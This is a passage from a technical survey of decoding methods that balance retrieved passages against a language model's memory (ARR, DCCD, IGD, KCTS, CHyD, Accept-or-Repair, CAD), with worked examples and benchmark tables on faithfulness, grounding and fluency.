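Jiang and colleagues attribute CoCoA's low scores, which may seem odd for a method that interpolates between memory and passage, to a difference between the paper and the public code. The code fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a full contrastive term, which puts CoCoA at τ = 1.5 in the power family, halfway between ordinary decoding and CAD at α = 1. This difference would also explain how CoCoA could follow more false passages than greedy decoding on NQ-Swap, a result its published formula could not easily produce.

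### Routing by confidence

Adaptive Regime Routing moves toward memory at some tokens and past the passage at others. The direction depends on which prediction has the more probable top token:

τ = 1 + s if the highest probability in p_ctx exceeds the highest in p_pri

τ = 1 − s otherwise

The strength s is the JS divergence between the two predictions divided by ln 2, so τ lies between 0 and 2. The method then combines the predictions with the power-family formula.

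Suppose the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 from memory, and assigns "Lyon" a higher probability when given the second of two false passages than when given the first. All the input probabilities are invented.

| | "Paris" | "Lyon" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pri | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| p_ctx, first passage | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| ARR, τ = 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| p_ctx, second passage | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
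| ARR, τ = 1.80 | <0.001 | >0.999 | <0.001 |

With the first passage, the model is more confident from memory than from the context, so ARR restores "Paris". With the second, the highest probability in p_ctx is 0.95, so the same rule pushes the answer further toward "Lyon". A fluent passage that states an answer outright can easily make a model this certain, whether the answer is true or false, so ARR still fails on most of the resistance set.

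The rule can also preserve a mistaken memory. In the World Cup example, the highest probability is 0.70 in p_pri and 0.45 in p_ctx, so ARR moves slightly toward memory and outputs "two".

Still, ARR did better overall than a fixed compromise between the two sources, with τ set to 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, ARR raised the score on the correction set from 40.75 to 75.00 but lowered it on the resistance set from 42.50 to 33.25. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised both scores, from 31.25 to 85.75 on the correction set and from 12.50 to 15.75 on the resistance set.

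Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to choosing the right direction, because a version with a fixed strength of 0.5 also beat the contrastive baselines. But the strength seems to matter too. With Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed-strength version averaged only 59.9 over the three sets, compared with 58.8 for ordinary decoding and 63.3 for the full method.

ARR had mixed results on instruction-tuned models. It raised resistance scores from 0.75 to 24.50 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 2.50 to 26.50 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The chat version of Llama-2-13B gained 10.5 points on the resistance set but lost 17.8 on the correction set, so it did worse overall. A product using that model would do better with ordinary decoding unless false passages were common.

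### Passages that contradict one another

Comparing a passage with the model's memory does not help when two passages disagree about something the model never learned. Benchmarks based on public facts can hide this problem. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier findings that models given conflicting passages favor the one that matches their memory. A model can therefore score well on such a benchmark without evaluating the documents.

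*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) removes this shortcut with a benchmark called DRQA. Its 568 questions are about invented facts about companies, such as the percentage by which a grocery chain called Lee's Market cut food waste in the second quarter of 2024. The tested models scored 0% without documents.

Each question comes with emails, chats, reports and other business documents of four types:

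- A correct document contains the current answer.
- A misinformation document gives a plausible wrong answer, with some tentative wording.
- A temporal document gives an answer that was valid six months to three years earlier. It is written in the present tense, and only its date shows that it is old.
- A noise document is on a related topic but does not answer the question.

Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding (DCCD) scores every document in two ways. For document confidence, q, the program asks the model whether the document contains enough information to answer the question, and measures the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Token confidence, c, measures how sharply the model predicts the next token when it receives only that document. The calculation of c resembles ECD's, with a Dirichlet distribution over the largest logits. The program computes q once per document and c at every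 token.

The two scores add up to s = q + c. The method then contrasts the document with the highest total and the one with the lowest:

final logits = logit_all + (s_high − s_low) · (logit_high − logit_low)

Here logit_all comes from a run with all the documents together. If one document scores 0.9 and 0.6, and another 0.1 and 0.3, the totals are 1.5 and 0.4, so the strength of the contrast is their difference, 1.1.

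The table gives the share of DRQA questions that the models answered correctly with five and ten documents in the input, as judged by another language model.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-3-medium (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, 5 documents | 11.4 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| CAD, 5 documents | 10.9 | 17.8 | 15.5 |
| DCCD, 5 documents | 16.7 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Ordinary decoding, 10 documents | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
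| CAD, 10 documents | 7.4 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| DCCD, 10 documents | 12.2 | 13.0 | 12.3 |

CAD does not help, as expected, because it weakens the influence of memory and here the competing answers all come from the documents. DCCD gains 4 to 5 points with five documents, and less on four public question-answering datasets.

The scores remain very low. If the correct document is always among the five, a system that picked one at random and read it perfectly would score 20%. The document check probably explains much of the difficulty. A document with an outdated or false figure also contains enough information to answer the question, so it can receive a high q. The check examines one document at a time, so it cannot compare their dates, and only the run with all the documents contains both dates. A noise document will often get the lowest score, and the contrast then removes irrelevant material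 without settling which figure is current.

An ablation with Qwen3.5-2B supports this emphasis on document choice. With five documents, dropping the token score changed accuracy by 0.2 points, while dropping the document score lowered it by 6.3 points, to below ordinary decoding. A wrong document can still support a sharp prediction. DCCD also takes a lot of computation, since each new token requires one model run per document plus one with all of them.

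### Whether a decoder should trust the passage

The methods differ on what a decoder should do when the model's memory conflicts with a retrieved passage. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) distinguishes methods that prioritize external text, methods that protect memory against misinformation, and methods that show the user an answer from each source.

Yu and colleagues take the first position with FIDES, arguing that a model that falls back on memory "undermines the core purpose of retrieval augmentation". *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) adopts a similar policy. Its method predicts whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. If so, it uses contrastive decoding to strengthen the passage's influence, and otherwise it uses greedy decoding.

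One argument for following the passage is that a model's memory cannot contain a company's private figures, as the zero scores on DRQA show, or events after its training. A user who asks what a contract or policy says also wants its actual content, even if it is unusual. Following the passage also preserves the operator's control, because correcting a document may not change the answer if the decoder sometimes overrides documents.

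A model's confidence in its memory is also a poor reason to overrule a document, because a well-known fact can be out of date, like Argentina's two World Cup titles. Jeripity Venkata found that models already resist contradictory passages more when the fact is well known, at least when the model's own answer is also an option. One Llama model followed the passage 84.6% of the time for the least certain facts and 53.8% of the time for the most certain.

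The argument for weighing the passage against the model's memory is that a false passage can do a lot of harm. For the known facts in TriState-Bench, a false passage was far worse than no passage. Anyone who can add a document to the index can exploit this, and a user who asks an ordinary factual question doesn't want the model to repeat an error from the passage. Jiang and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that the passage is always more reliable than memory.

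In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) present Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which has a strict mode for users who want answers based on the supplied text and a truth mode for users who want factually correct answers. The prompt states the mode, and the method does not infer it.

IGD runs the model under three kinds of prompt. The user prompt contains the question, the instruction and all the retrieved text. A context prompt contains the most relevant excerpt and tells the model to follow it. A memory prompt asks for an answer without any passage, and IGD averages the predictions from three versions of this prompt. It combines them as

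p(y) ∝ p_user(y) · ( p_context(y) / p_memory(y) )^λ

A positive λ favours the passage and a negative one favours memory. IGD changes the user prediction only if the JS divergence between the context and memory predictions exceeds 0.10. The sign of λ then depends on the mode and on the confidence of the context and memory predictions, which IGD computes from their entropy. The initial weight on the passage is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. In strict mode, λ turns negative only if the memory prediction is more than nine times as confident as the context prediction. In truth mode, λ turns positive only if the context prediction is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory prediction. IGD also weakens the adjustment if the excerpt does not support the answer or the three memory prompts give inconsistent answers.

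IGD skips this calculation and outputs the remembered answer if the memory prompts agree, the memory prediction makes the remembered answer at least three times as likely as the passage's answer, and the user prediction does not favour the passage's answer.

Jin and colleagues tested five models on three datasets with correct passages and three with false ones. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-14B. When the passages are false, a response counts as correct if it gives the true answer in truth mode or the passage's answer in strict mode.

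| Mode and passages | Ordinary decoding | IGD |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, correct passages | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Truth, false passages | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| Strict, correct passages | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| Strict, false passages | 82.5 | 90.1 |

In truth mode, the prompt warned the model that the passage might be misleading, but ordinary decoding still scored only 30.0 with false passages. IGD recovered most of the model's own knowledge but lost nearly 5 points when the passage was correct. Based on these averages, truth mode helps overall if more than about 10% of passages are false. The share could well be lower than that in a carefully maintained index, and it could be higher in results from the open web.

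Removing the setting for the user's mode lowered accuracy with false passages by 10.6 points in truth mode and 6.7 in strict mode, so stating the user's intention contributed much of the improvement. Oddly, removing the shortcut, which can only insert remembered answers, made the model follow false passages less often in strict mode, lowering accuracy from 90.1 to 86.0.

Knowing the user's intention also does not always show which source to trust. A user who wants the truth may ask about a private figure or a recent event. In truth mode, IGD would then start from a preference for the model's memory, which has no answer or an outdated one. The tests do not cover this situation, because their conflict datasets treat the original answer as true and the passage's replacement as false.

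No rule that uses only p_pri and p_ctx can determine whether a passage is true, because a true passage and a false one can produce the same probabilities. The rule would need other information, such as the date and author of the passage, whether the fact can change over time, whether independent sources agree, and how often the index contains errors. Search systems often store dates and sources, but none of the decoding rules above uses them directly. In the World Cup case, a passage dated after the model's training data would explain why the model's memory gives a different number. A recent date would not make the Lyon passage more credible, since France has not moved its capital. To reject that passage, the decoder would need evidence that its source is unreliable.

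## Checking support during and after generation

CAD and its variants adjust how much a passage influences the model's prediction, but they do not check whether the passage supports what the model writes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in a passage and makes a false statement. The fact caused the statement, but the passage does not support it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source that causes a statement contributive and a source that supports it corroborative. A passage can also support an answer without influencing it, if the model produces the answer from memory.

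*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) measures how well the evidence's influence on a sentence predicts whether the evidence supports it. For each sentence of a finished answer, it compares the log probability of the tokens with and without the evidence. The average difference is the PMI that CAD amplifies, and a small value marks the sentence as possibly unsupported. On RAGTruth, this score separated unsupported from supported sentences with an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.853 for a language model that judged support directly. On a benchmark of short answers, where a model can often answer from memory, the AUROCs were 0.603 and 0.714. Influence is therefore a useful but incomplete indicator of support, because an unsupported sentence on the passage's topic can also become more likely when the passage is present.

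### Judging an unfinished sentence

An early attempt to build a support check into generation came in October 2023. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, left the language model unchanged and added a classifier, f(y, k), which estimates the probability that a text y is grounded in a reference text k. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, k, grounded) ∝ P(y | x) · f(y, k)

where x is the input. Suppose the model's probabilities are those of p_ctx in the World Cup example, and the classifier gives "two" a score of 0.1, "three" 0.9 and "other" 0.2. The products are 0.045, 0.36 and 0.03, so "three" ends up with a probability of 0.83.

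Unlike CAD, this rule can correct an answer even when the passage barely changed the model's prediction, but only if the classifier is very confident. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.95 and "three" 0.01, classifier scores of 0.01 for "two" and 0.99 for "three" only just put "three" ahead.

The main difficulty is that a classifier evaluates whole statements, but a decoder must select each token before the statement is complete. The fragment "Argentina has won" is neither supported nor unsupported. "Argentina has won two" could end as "two World Cups", which is wrong, or as "two World Cups since 1980", which the passage supports. The score of an unfinished text therefore has to estimate whether the finished text will be grounded.

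Earlier methods trained such classifiers on texts cut off at random, or gave every token the label of the whole text. Both can penalise harmless words that come before an error. Choi and colleagues instead trained a detector called RIPA, labelling every token before the first unsupported one 1 and the rest 0. They generated the training errors automatically by replacing the reference text with an unrelated one. For some examples they also cut the answer at a random point and had a model finish it at a high temperature. Some of these completions may be acceptable, so the labels are noisy.

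KCTS combines the detector with a tree search. To choose one token, it repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Starting from the text so far, it follows the most promising branch of possible continuations. It favours branches with high groundedness scores and branches that the model considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the branch, it adds the model's 50 most likely next tokens.
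3. RIPA scores the partial text, which avoids having to write out the whole answer.
4. The search averages this score into the value of every earlier token on the branch.

It then outputs the next token whose branch it visited most often.

The researchers tested the method on Wikipedia-based conversations with Flan-T5-XL, a now-obsolete 3-billion-parameter model. An automatic groundedness score rose from 75.7 with ordinary sampling to 87.9 when RIPA reweighted the candidate tokens, and to 91.8 with the tree search, so most of the gain came from the detector. On news summaries, the search did no better than reweighting. The search also takes a lot of computation, because 50 rounds require running both the language model and the detector 50 times for each token. Applying it to only the first five tokens gave a score of 85.9 with much less computation.

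The search can still miss errors. In one conversation, a user asked whether fish protein powder smells and tastes good, but the reference text discussed only its processing, purity and use as a food ingredient. KCTS answered that the powder was a good source of protein with a good taste.

Some methods reduce computation by checking only selected words. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) does this for models that describe images. Its method accepts mentions of objects that seem well grounded. For a risky mention, it goes back to the point before the word, suppresses the word's synonyms and generates that part again.

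### Guaranteed quotations

If the score f can only be 0 or 1, the same formula becomes a hard constraint, because a token with a score of 0 can't be generated. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses such a constraint for quotations. Its method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), is intended for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase of an approved procedure may not be acceptable.

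The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts extraction mode. From then on, the program changes the logits as follows:

new logit(v) = logit(v) if v continues a span found in a retrieved passage, or closes the bracket

new logit(v) = −∞ otherwise

A closing bracket returns the model to free text, and an answer can switch back and forth several times. If no token can continue the span, the program closes the bracket itself.

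Suppose a passage reads "The company was founded in 1998 and went public in 2012". After "[went public in", the model can only write "2012" or close the bracket. It cannot write "2011" inside the quotation, even if that is the date it learned in training, but it can close the bracket and write "2011" outside.

Text generated in extraction mode is guaranteed to appear word for word, without gaps, in at least one retrieved passage. This guarantee does not cover text outside the brackets, the choice of quotation or the truth of the passage. The model also does not have to quote anything.

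Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with SEMQA, which uses the same bracketed quotations but lets the model write them freely. The table shows averages over four datasets, with SEMQA first in each cell. Exact match measures whether the quotation is the expected answer.

| Model | Verbatim quotations | Exact match | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% → 100.0% | 20.1 → 21.4 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
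| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% → 98.5% | 24.1 → 28.4 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% → 100.0% | 32.8 → 32.6 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

The remaining failures seem to occur when the model produces a token that combines the bracket with a letter, such as "[S", which does not start extraction mode.

Exact match is much lower than the share of verbatim quotations, partly because the reference answers in one dataset are whole free-form sentences, which almost never match a short quotation. The constraint can also lead the model to choose worse quotations. When Signé and colleagues added four irrelevant passages to questions about aviation and space, 98.6% of Mistral-Nemo's quotations were verbatim under CHyD, but exact match was 26.0, compared with 29.9 under SEMQA.

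CHyD about doubles the average time per answer, and the slowdown is greater for long passages. On a medical dataset with passages of about 830 tokens, CHyD took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer, while SEMQA took 1.6 to 2.5 seconds.

A verbatim quotation can also mislead. If the passage says "The agency has not approved the drug", CHyD allows the answer "The agency has [approved the drug]". The quoted words are an exact, continuous part of the passage, but the answer reverses its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks how many aircraft an airline operated in breach of safety rules. The correct number is 117, but an older copying method called NEST copied a single digit from the passage and wrote "1[1] aircraft". Signé and colleagues acknowledge that CHyD leaves the choice of quotation to the language model.

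### When a constraint rules out the right passage

A constraint can also prevent a model from reaching the right evidence. The model in Li, Jin and colleagues' *RetroLLM* (2024) has no separate search system. It generates the evidence itself, and an index limits it to token sequences that occur in Wikipedia.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the index contains two sentences: "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of America is Washington D.C." After "The capital", the model has to choose between "city" and "of". "Of" is a natural choice, but it leaves only the sentence about America. Every token is valid and the resulting evidence is a real quotation, but choosing "of" has excluded the sentence that answers the question. Li and colleagues call this false pruning.

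Large collections make the problem worse. With 21 million passages, almost any short opening is possible, and the model chooses one without access to the text that follows it. The evidence lost relevance mainly in its first 13 tokens. On three question-answering datasets, a simple version of the constraint averaged 27.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% without any constraint.

RetroLLM reduces the problem in two ways. The model first writes a few key phrases, which the program uses with other search terms to select a small set of documents. The program then looks ahead to the text around these phrases and raises the scores of tokens that lead to relevant passages. The full system reached 66.0%, compared with 44.3% when the look-ahead was removed.

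The problem is milder in CHyD because it quotes from a few passages that a search system has selected. The model can also close the bracket and start another quotation, but it cannot delete what it has written.

### Accepting or repairing a finished answer

A program can avoid judging unfinished text by waiting for the complete answer. Accept-or-Repair, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, does this for short answers without any training:

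1. The model answers the question with the passage, using ordinary sampling.
2. The program checks whether the answer occurs in the passage as a sequence of whole words, ignoring capital letters, articles and most punctuation. If it does, the program returns the answer unchanged.
3. If not, the model also answers the question without the passage. This remembered answer serves to screen replacements.
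4. The program generates a replacement with CAD at α = 1. If that fails, it tries the contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage, at α = 2. It returns the first replacement that passes both the support test and a "memory veto".
5. If neither passes, it returns the first replacement that the veto allows. If there is none, it keeps the original answer.

For open questions, the veto rejects a replacement that repeats the remembered answer when that answer is not in the passage. Such a replacement has already failed the support test, so the veto affects the result only in step 5.

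For multiple-choice questions, an answer passes the support test if it is the only option whose text occurs in the passage. The veto compares how many of each option's words occur there. If another option matches better than the remembered one, the veto blocks the remembered option during repair. In one example, the question is what would most likely form a fossil, and a false passage stresses the role of minerals. Qwen3-14B's answer was "a bone" under both ordinary sampling and CAD. After the veto blocked that option, its answer was "a mineral", which the passage supports.

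The basketball question shows the benefit of step 2. The model's first answer, "111", occurs in the passage, so the program keeps it and CAD cannot change it to "two".

The World Cup question is harder because the passage lists the three winning years but contains neither "two" nor "three". Greedy decoding first produces "two", which fails the test. CAD then produces "three", which also fails. If the second repair fails too, the program returns "three", since the veto blocks only the remembered "two". But if the second repair were "2022", the program would return that instead, because it occurs in the passage.

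### Where constant contrast does harm

Lee and colleagues compared Accept-or-Repair with eight other methods, using the same six models and five datasets as in their test of different contrasts. The table shows the change in score relative to ordinary sampling. "Strict prompt" is an instruction to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The last column gives the share of correct answers on ordinary passages that each method changed to wrong ones.

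| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages | Correct made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 12.2% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 3.9% |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 11.9% |
| NWCAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.9% |
| Contrast with another question's passage | +5.8 | −0.3 | 9.7% |
| Contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage | +5.8 | 0.0 | 8.7% |
| Strict prompt | +2.2 | 0.0 | 3.7% |
| Strict prompt with CAD | +9.6 | −3.6 | 15.8% |
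| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 0.02% |

Accept-or-Repair changed only 4 of 24,639 correct answers to wrong ones. In all four cases, the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, as with "Ghana" in "Ghanaian".

To locate the harm done by the other methods, Lee and colleagues split each change in score by whether the first answer passed the support test:

change = P(S) · Δ_S + P(not S) · Δ_not S

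S means that the first answer is supported, and each Δ is the average change in score for that group. On ordinary passages, 83.6% of first answers were supported. CAD lowered the score of these answers by 4.1 points on average, which contributes 0.836 × (−4.1), or −3.4 points. It raised the score of the remaining 16.4% by about 8 points, which contributes +1.3 points. Together, these give the overall loss of 2.1 points.

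CAD therefore improves unsupported answers but harms supported ones. Leaving the supported answers unchanged removes the 3.4-point loss and keeps the 1.3-point gain. When Lee and colleagues applied CAD only to unsupported answers, its score on ordinary passages rose from 72.6 to 76.0, compared with 74.7 for ordinary sampling. Its score on false passages hardly changed. The same restriction also improved the overall averages of the other seven baselines.

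The repairs still need contrast. Replacing the contrastive repairs with new ordinary samples lowered the overall average by 3.9 points. Telling the model that its answer did not occur in the passage also worked poorly, because the model repeated 45% of the rejected answers.

The 12.5-point gain on false passages combines gains of 8.3 points on NQ-Swap and 16.8 on FaithEval, which is multiple choice. For most FaithEval questions, the passage contained the text of either none of the options or several of them, so no answer could pass the support test. Much of the FaithEval gain came from the veto. Without it, Accept-or-Repair scored 74.0 on FaithEval, almost the same as CAD's 73.7, while CAD with the veto scored 79.2. When every method had the veto, Accept-or-Repair still led the next best by 2.5 points overall.

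Generating and checking the answers used 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On ordinary passages, where most answers need no repair, Accept-or-Repair took 1.30 times as long, about the same as CAD.

The choice of test also matters. In a separate comparison on open questions, Lee and colleagues used several signals to decide which initial answers to replace with CAD's. They replaced the same number of answers in every row of the table except the first.

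| Answers replaced | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | +5.5 | −2.1 |
| Those the model considered least likely | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Those whose probability the passage raised least | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Those the model itself judged least supported | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| Those with the lowest entailment score | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Those absent from the passage | +5.9 | +1.3 |

The method in the third row chooses by influence, and it did worse than searching the passage for the answer. That word search also flagged 99.5% of the NQ-Swap answers that repeated the original, memorized answer. Answer probability, the model's own judgement and entailment each flagged only about 55%.

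### Paraphrases, multi-step answers and wrong names

A word search works unusually well on these tests because the expected answer is nearly always a phrase from the passage. A correct paraphrase fails the word search, and the repair may replace it with the passage's wording. That change raises F1 even if the meaning stays the same.

Accept-or-Repair did less well when scored by two language-model judges that accept paraphrases. With Qwen2.5-32B as judge, it gained 3.9 points on NQ-Swap and only 0.3 on ordinary passages. With Gemma-4-31B, it gained 7.1 points on NQ-Swap, and the overall average implies a loss of about 0.3 on ordinary passages. Most of the 2.3-point gain on ordinary passages therefore seems to reflect wording. By the judges' scores, the method also spoiled 1.6% to 1.7% of acceptable answers, many more than by exact matching. CAD spoiled far more, 5.9% to 7.8%.

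Loosening the word search does not solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues accepted answers that only partly matched a phrase in the passage, the overall average fell by up to 1.8 points, and more answers from the model's memory passed the check on NQ-Swap.

Longer texts need a check that can recognise paraphrase. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with citations, splits each paragraph into atomic claims and tests whether the cited sources entail them. If a claim seems unsupported, the system checks it again against the full text of the sources, then revises or removes it. EvidenceRL uses a similar entailment check as a reward during training. Both systems depend on entailment judgements, which can be inaccurate.

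Multi-step questions expose another weakness of the word search, which checks the answer but not the reasoning. HotpotQA gives the model two relevant paragraphs and up to eight irrelevant ones, and a name from any of these paragraphs passes. "Yes" and "no" always pass, whether or not they are right. An answer that requires counting, such as "three" in the World Cup example, fails if the passage does not state the number. Accept-or-Repair still raised the HotpotQA score from 63.5 to 65.2, while CAD lowered it to 60.8, but the gain was only 0.2 points when judged by Qwen2.5-32B.

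The program also accepts a wrong name or number if it occurs in the passage. It would have accepted "two" as the model's first answer to the basketball question, because that word is in the passage. About 15% of the answers accepted on ordinary passages had an F1 below 0.5, and many of these were probably wrong.

For one-sentence answers, the test ignores function words and words from the question, then requires every remaining word to appear somewhere in the passage. It does not check how those words relate. With the passage about the company founded in 1998, the sentence "The company was founded in 2012" would pass, because all of its words appear in the passage.

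## What the pull does to fluency, length and diversity

An answer can be faithful to the retrieved evidence and still repeat itself, stop halfway through a name, or copy a long sentence where one word would do. Scores that measure how well the evidence supports an answer mostly miss these faults, so researchers measure them separately.

### Measuring the quality of the text

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. Li and colleagues, who introduced contrastive decoding, multiply the values for n = 2, 3 and 4 to get a single diversity score. For "two two two two", the three fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the score is 0.17. A text that never repeats a pair of adjacent words scores 1, even if the words are random.

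When OPT-13B continued Wikipedia articles for 256 tokens, greedy decoding fell into loops and scored 0.03 for diversity. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, scored 0.92. Greedy decoding still scored higher for coherence, measured as the cosine similarity between the prompt and its continuation (0.63 versus 0.55 for nucleus sampling), because repetitive text stays on topic.

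MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. *GUARD* (2025) describes two kinds of error a generator can make. It can produce text that people would be unlikely to write, or fail to produce text that they would write. If P is the distribution of human text and Q that of generated text, KL(Q ‖ P) measures the first error and KL(P ‖ Q) the second. Either divergence can be infinite, so MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture, λP + (1 − λ)Q. Varying λ traces a curve, and the score is the area under it, where higher is better. MAUVE doesn't use the retrieved passage, so fluent false answers can score as well as true ones.

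Overlap with the source is usually a count of shared words. One version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the passage, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the answer. The table applies this measure to the passage "The company was founded in 1998 and went public in 2012".

| Answer | Overlap | Agrees with the passage |
|---|---|---|
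| "The company went public in 2012" | 1.00 | yes |
| "Its shares have traded since 2012" | 0.17 | yes |
| "The company was founded in 2012" | 1.00 | no |

Entropy describes the model's next-token distribution, not the finished text. The information content of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the probability-weighted average of this quantity over the vocabulary. High entropy can mean that the model has little basis for predicting the next token, or that there are many good ways to continue. Entropy can also be low when the model assigns most of the probability to a wrong token.

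None of these metrics measures how much of the evidence a system uses, because a model can score well by phrasing one fact in many ways. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) calls this confusion between varied wording and varied facts the "textual diversity confound". In its experiments, textual diversity had a correlation of only 0.13 with task success and was almost independent of how much evidence the texts drew on.

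### Contrast can make a model less certain

CAD sharpens some predictions and flattens others. Suppose the model is nearly sure of the next token without the passage, and slightly less sure with it:

| | first token | second token | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pri | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| p_ctx | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The passage made the second token five times as likely, and CAD amplifies that change. Sampling produces the second token 38% of the time instead of 10%, and greedy decoding also chooses it when α is above about 1.3. With the same p_ctx and a p_pri of (0.50, 0.50), CAD would have sharpened the prediction to (0.99, 0.01). CAD flattens the prediction whenever the passage reduces the leading token's advantage without removing it.

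This matters for fluency because grammar nearly determines many of the tokens in a sentence. For those tokens, both predictions are close to certain, and the small differences between them often have nothing to do with the facts in the passage, as with the earlier choice between "in" and "during".

### The plausibility constraint

The constraint that Li and colleagues added to contrastive decoding limits such damage. Applied to CAD, it keeps a token y only if

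p_ctx(y) ≥ β · (highest probability in p_ctx)

and gives every other token a probability of zero. In the example above, β = 0.1 sets the limit at 0.09, so the second token survives with its inflated probability of 0.38. With β = 0.2 the limit is 0.18, and only the first token remains.

When Li and colleagues removed the constraint from GPT-2 XL, the output became gibberish that never repeated itself. Diversity rose from 0.89 to 1.0, but MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01 and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. CAD depends less on the constraint because it also multiplies by p_ctx.

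The next table applies two values of β to the steps from the earlier examples. The second column gives the probability of the token that CAD might promote, relative to the probability of the most likely token. For "three", the comparison is with "two" instead.

| Token | Relative probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup, "three" | 0.89 | keeps | keeps |
| Function word, "during" | 0.20 | keeps | removes |
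| Basketball, "two" | 0.29 | keeps | removes |
| Strongly memorized "two", "three" | 0.01 | removes | removes |

With β = 0.3, CAD at α = 1 chooses correctly at the first three steps. At the fourth, the constraint removes the correct answer before the contrast is applied, so no value of α can restore it. A constraint strict enough to preserve fluency therefore also keeps the answers the model has memorized most strongly, including outdated ones.

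### Answers that run on, stop early or break down

Ending an answer is also a choice between tokens, so contrast distorts it too. Jiang and colleagues derive this effect from their power family, in which the log odds of any two tokens are linear in τ, including a token that continues the answer and the token that stops it. Any τ above 1 exaggerates the passage's effect on this choice, so the answer runs too long if the passage makes continuing more likely and ends too soon if it makes stopping more likely. Suppose that after a complete answer the model would continue with probability 0.20 without the passage and 0.40 with it. Ordinary greedy decoding stops, but CAD at α = 1 raises the probability of continuing to 0.64, so greedy decoding continues.

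Jiang and colleagues observed three kinds of failure, each typical of one base model.

When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2, which is CAD at α = 1, it ran on, copying a whole sentence from the passage about Sudan and its 200 to 255 known pyramids.

Qwen2.5-7B stopped after the first part of a name. "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander", "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", and "Sargasso Sea" became "Sargasso".

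Mistral-7B collapsed into filler, such as long rows of underscores, the bare word "Instructions:", or a copyright notice from a tutoring website.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the early stops to Qwen's strong tendency to stop when it has no passage, but this does not fit the derivation. CAD divides by p_pri, so it lowers the probability of a stop token that p_pri favours. An early stop requires the passage to have raised the odds of stopping, which can happen even when stopping is very unlikely in both predictions. Suppose that after "Alexander" the model gives "Fleming" a probability of 0.999 and the stop token 0.0001 without the passage, and 0.97 and 0.02 with it. CAD at α = 1 then gives the stop token 0.81. A plausibility constraint with β = 0.1 would prevent this error, since 0.02 is far below the limit of 0.097, but it would not prevent the run-on answer, where continuing and stopping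 are both plausible.

The damage grows as the pull gets stronger, at a rate that varies by model. The table gives exact match on the agreement set of TriState-Bench, where the model can already answer correctly without the passage and the passage confirms the answer.

| α | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 64.8 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 93.8 |
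| 0.25 | 41.5 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 92.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 85.5 |
| 0.75 | 24.5 | 47.0 | 49.3 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 72.5 |

Llama3-8B scored 91.0 on the same questions without any passage. Adding the passage lowered its score by 26 points under ordinary decoding, probably because the passage already led to longer answers, and CAD extended the trend.

Interpolation doesn't overshoot in this way, because its log odds always lie between those of the two predictions it combines. Consistent with this, Shihab and colleagues report that Grounded Decoding produces text with fluency comparable to the methods it outperformed.

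### Why CAD gains in some studies and loses in others

CAD lowered Llama3-8B's exact match from 31.61 to 14.76 on Natural Questions with correct passages, and from 54.40 to 18.55 on TriviaQA. Other studies report gains on Natural Questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | α | Ordinary → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | LLaMA-30B, base | 1 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
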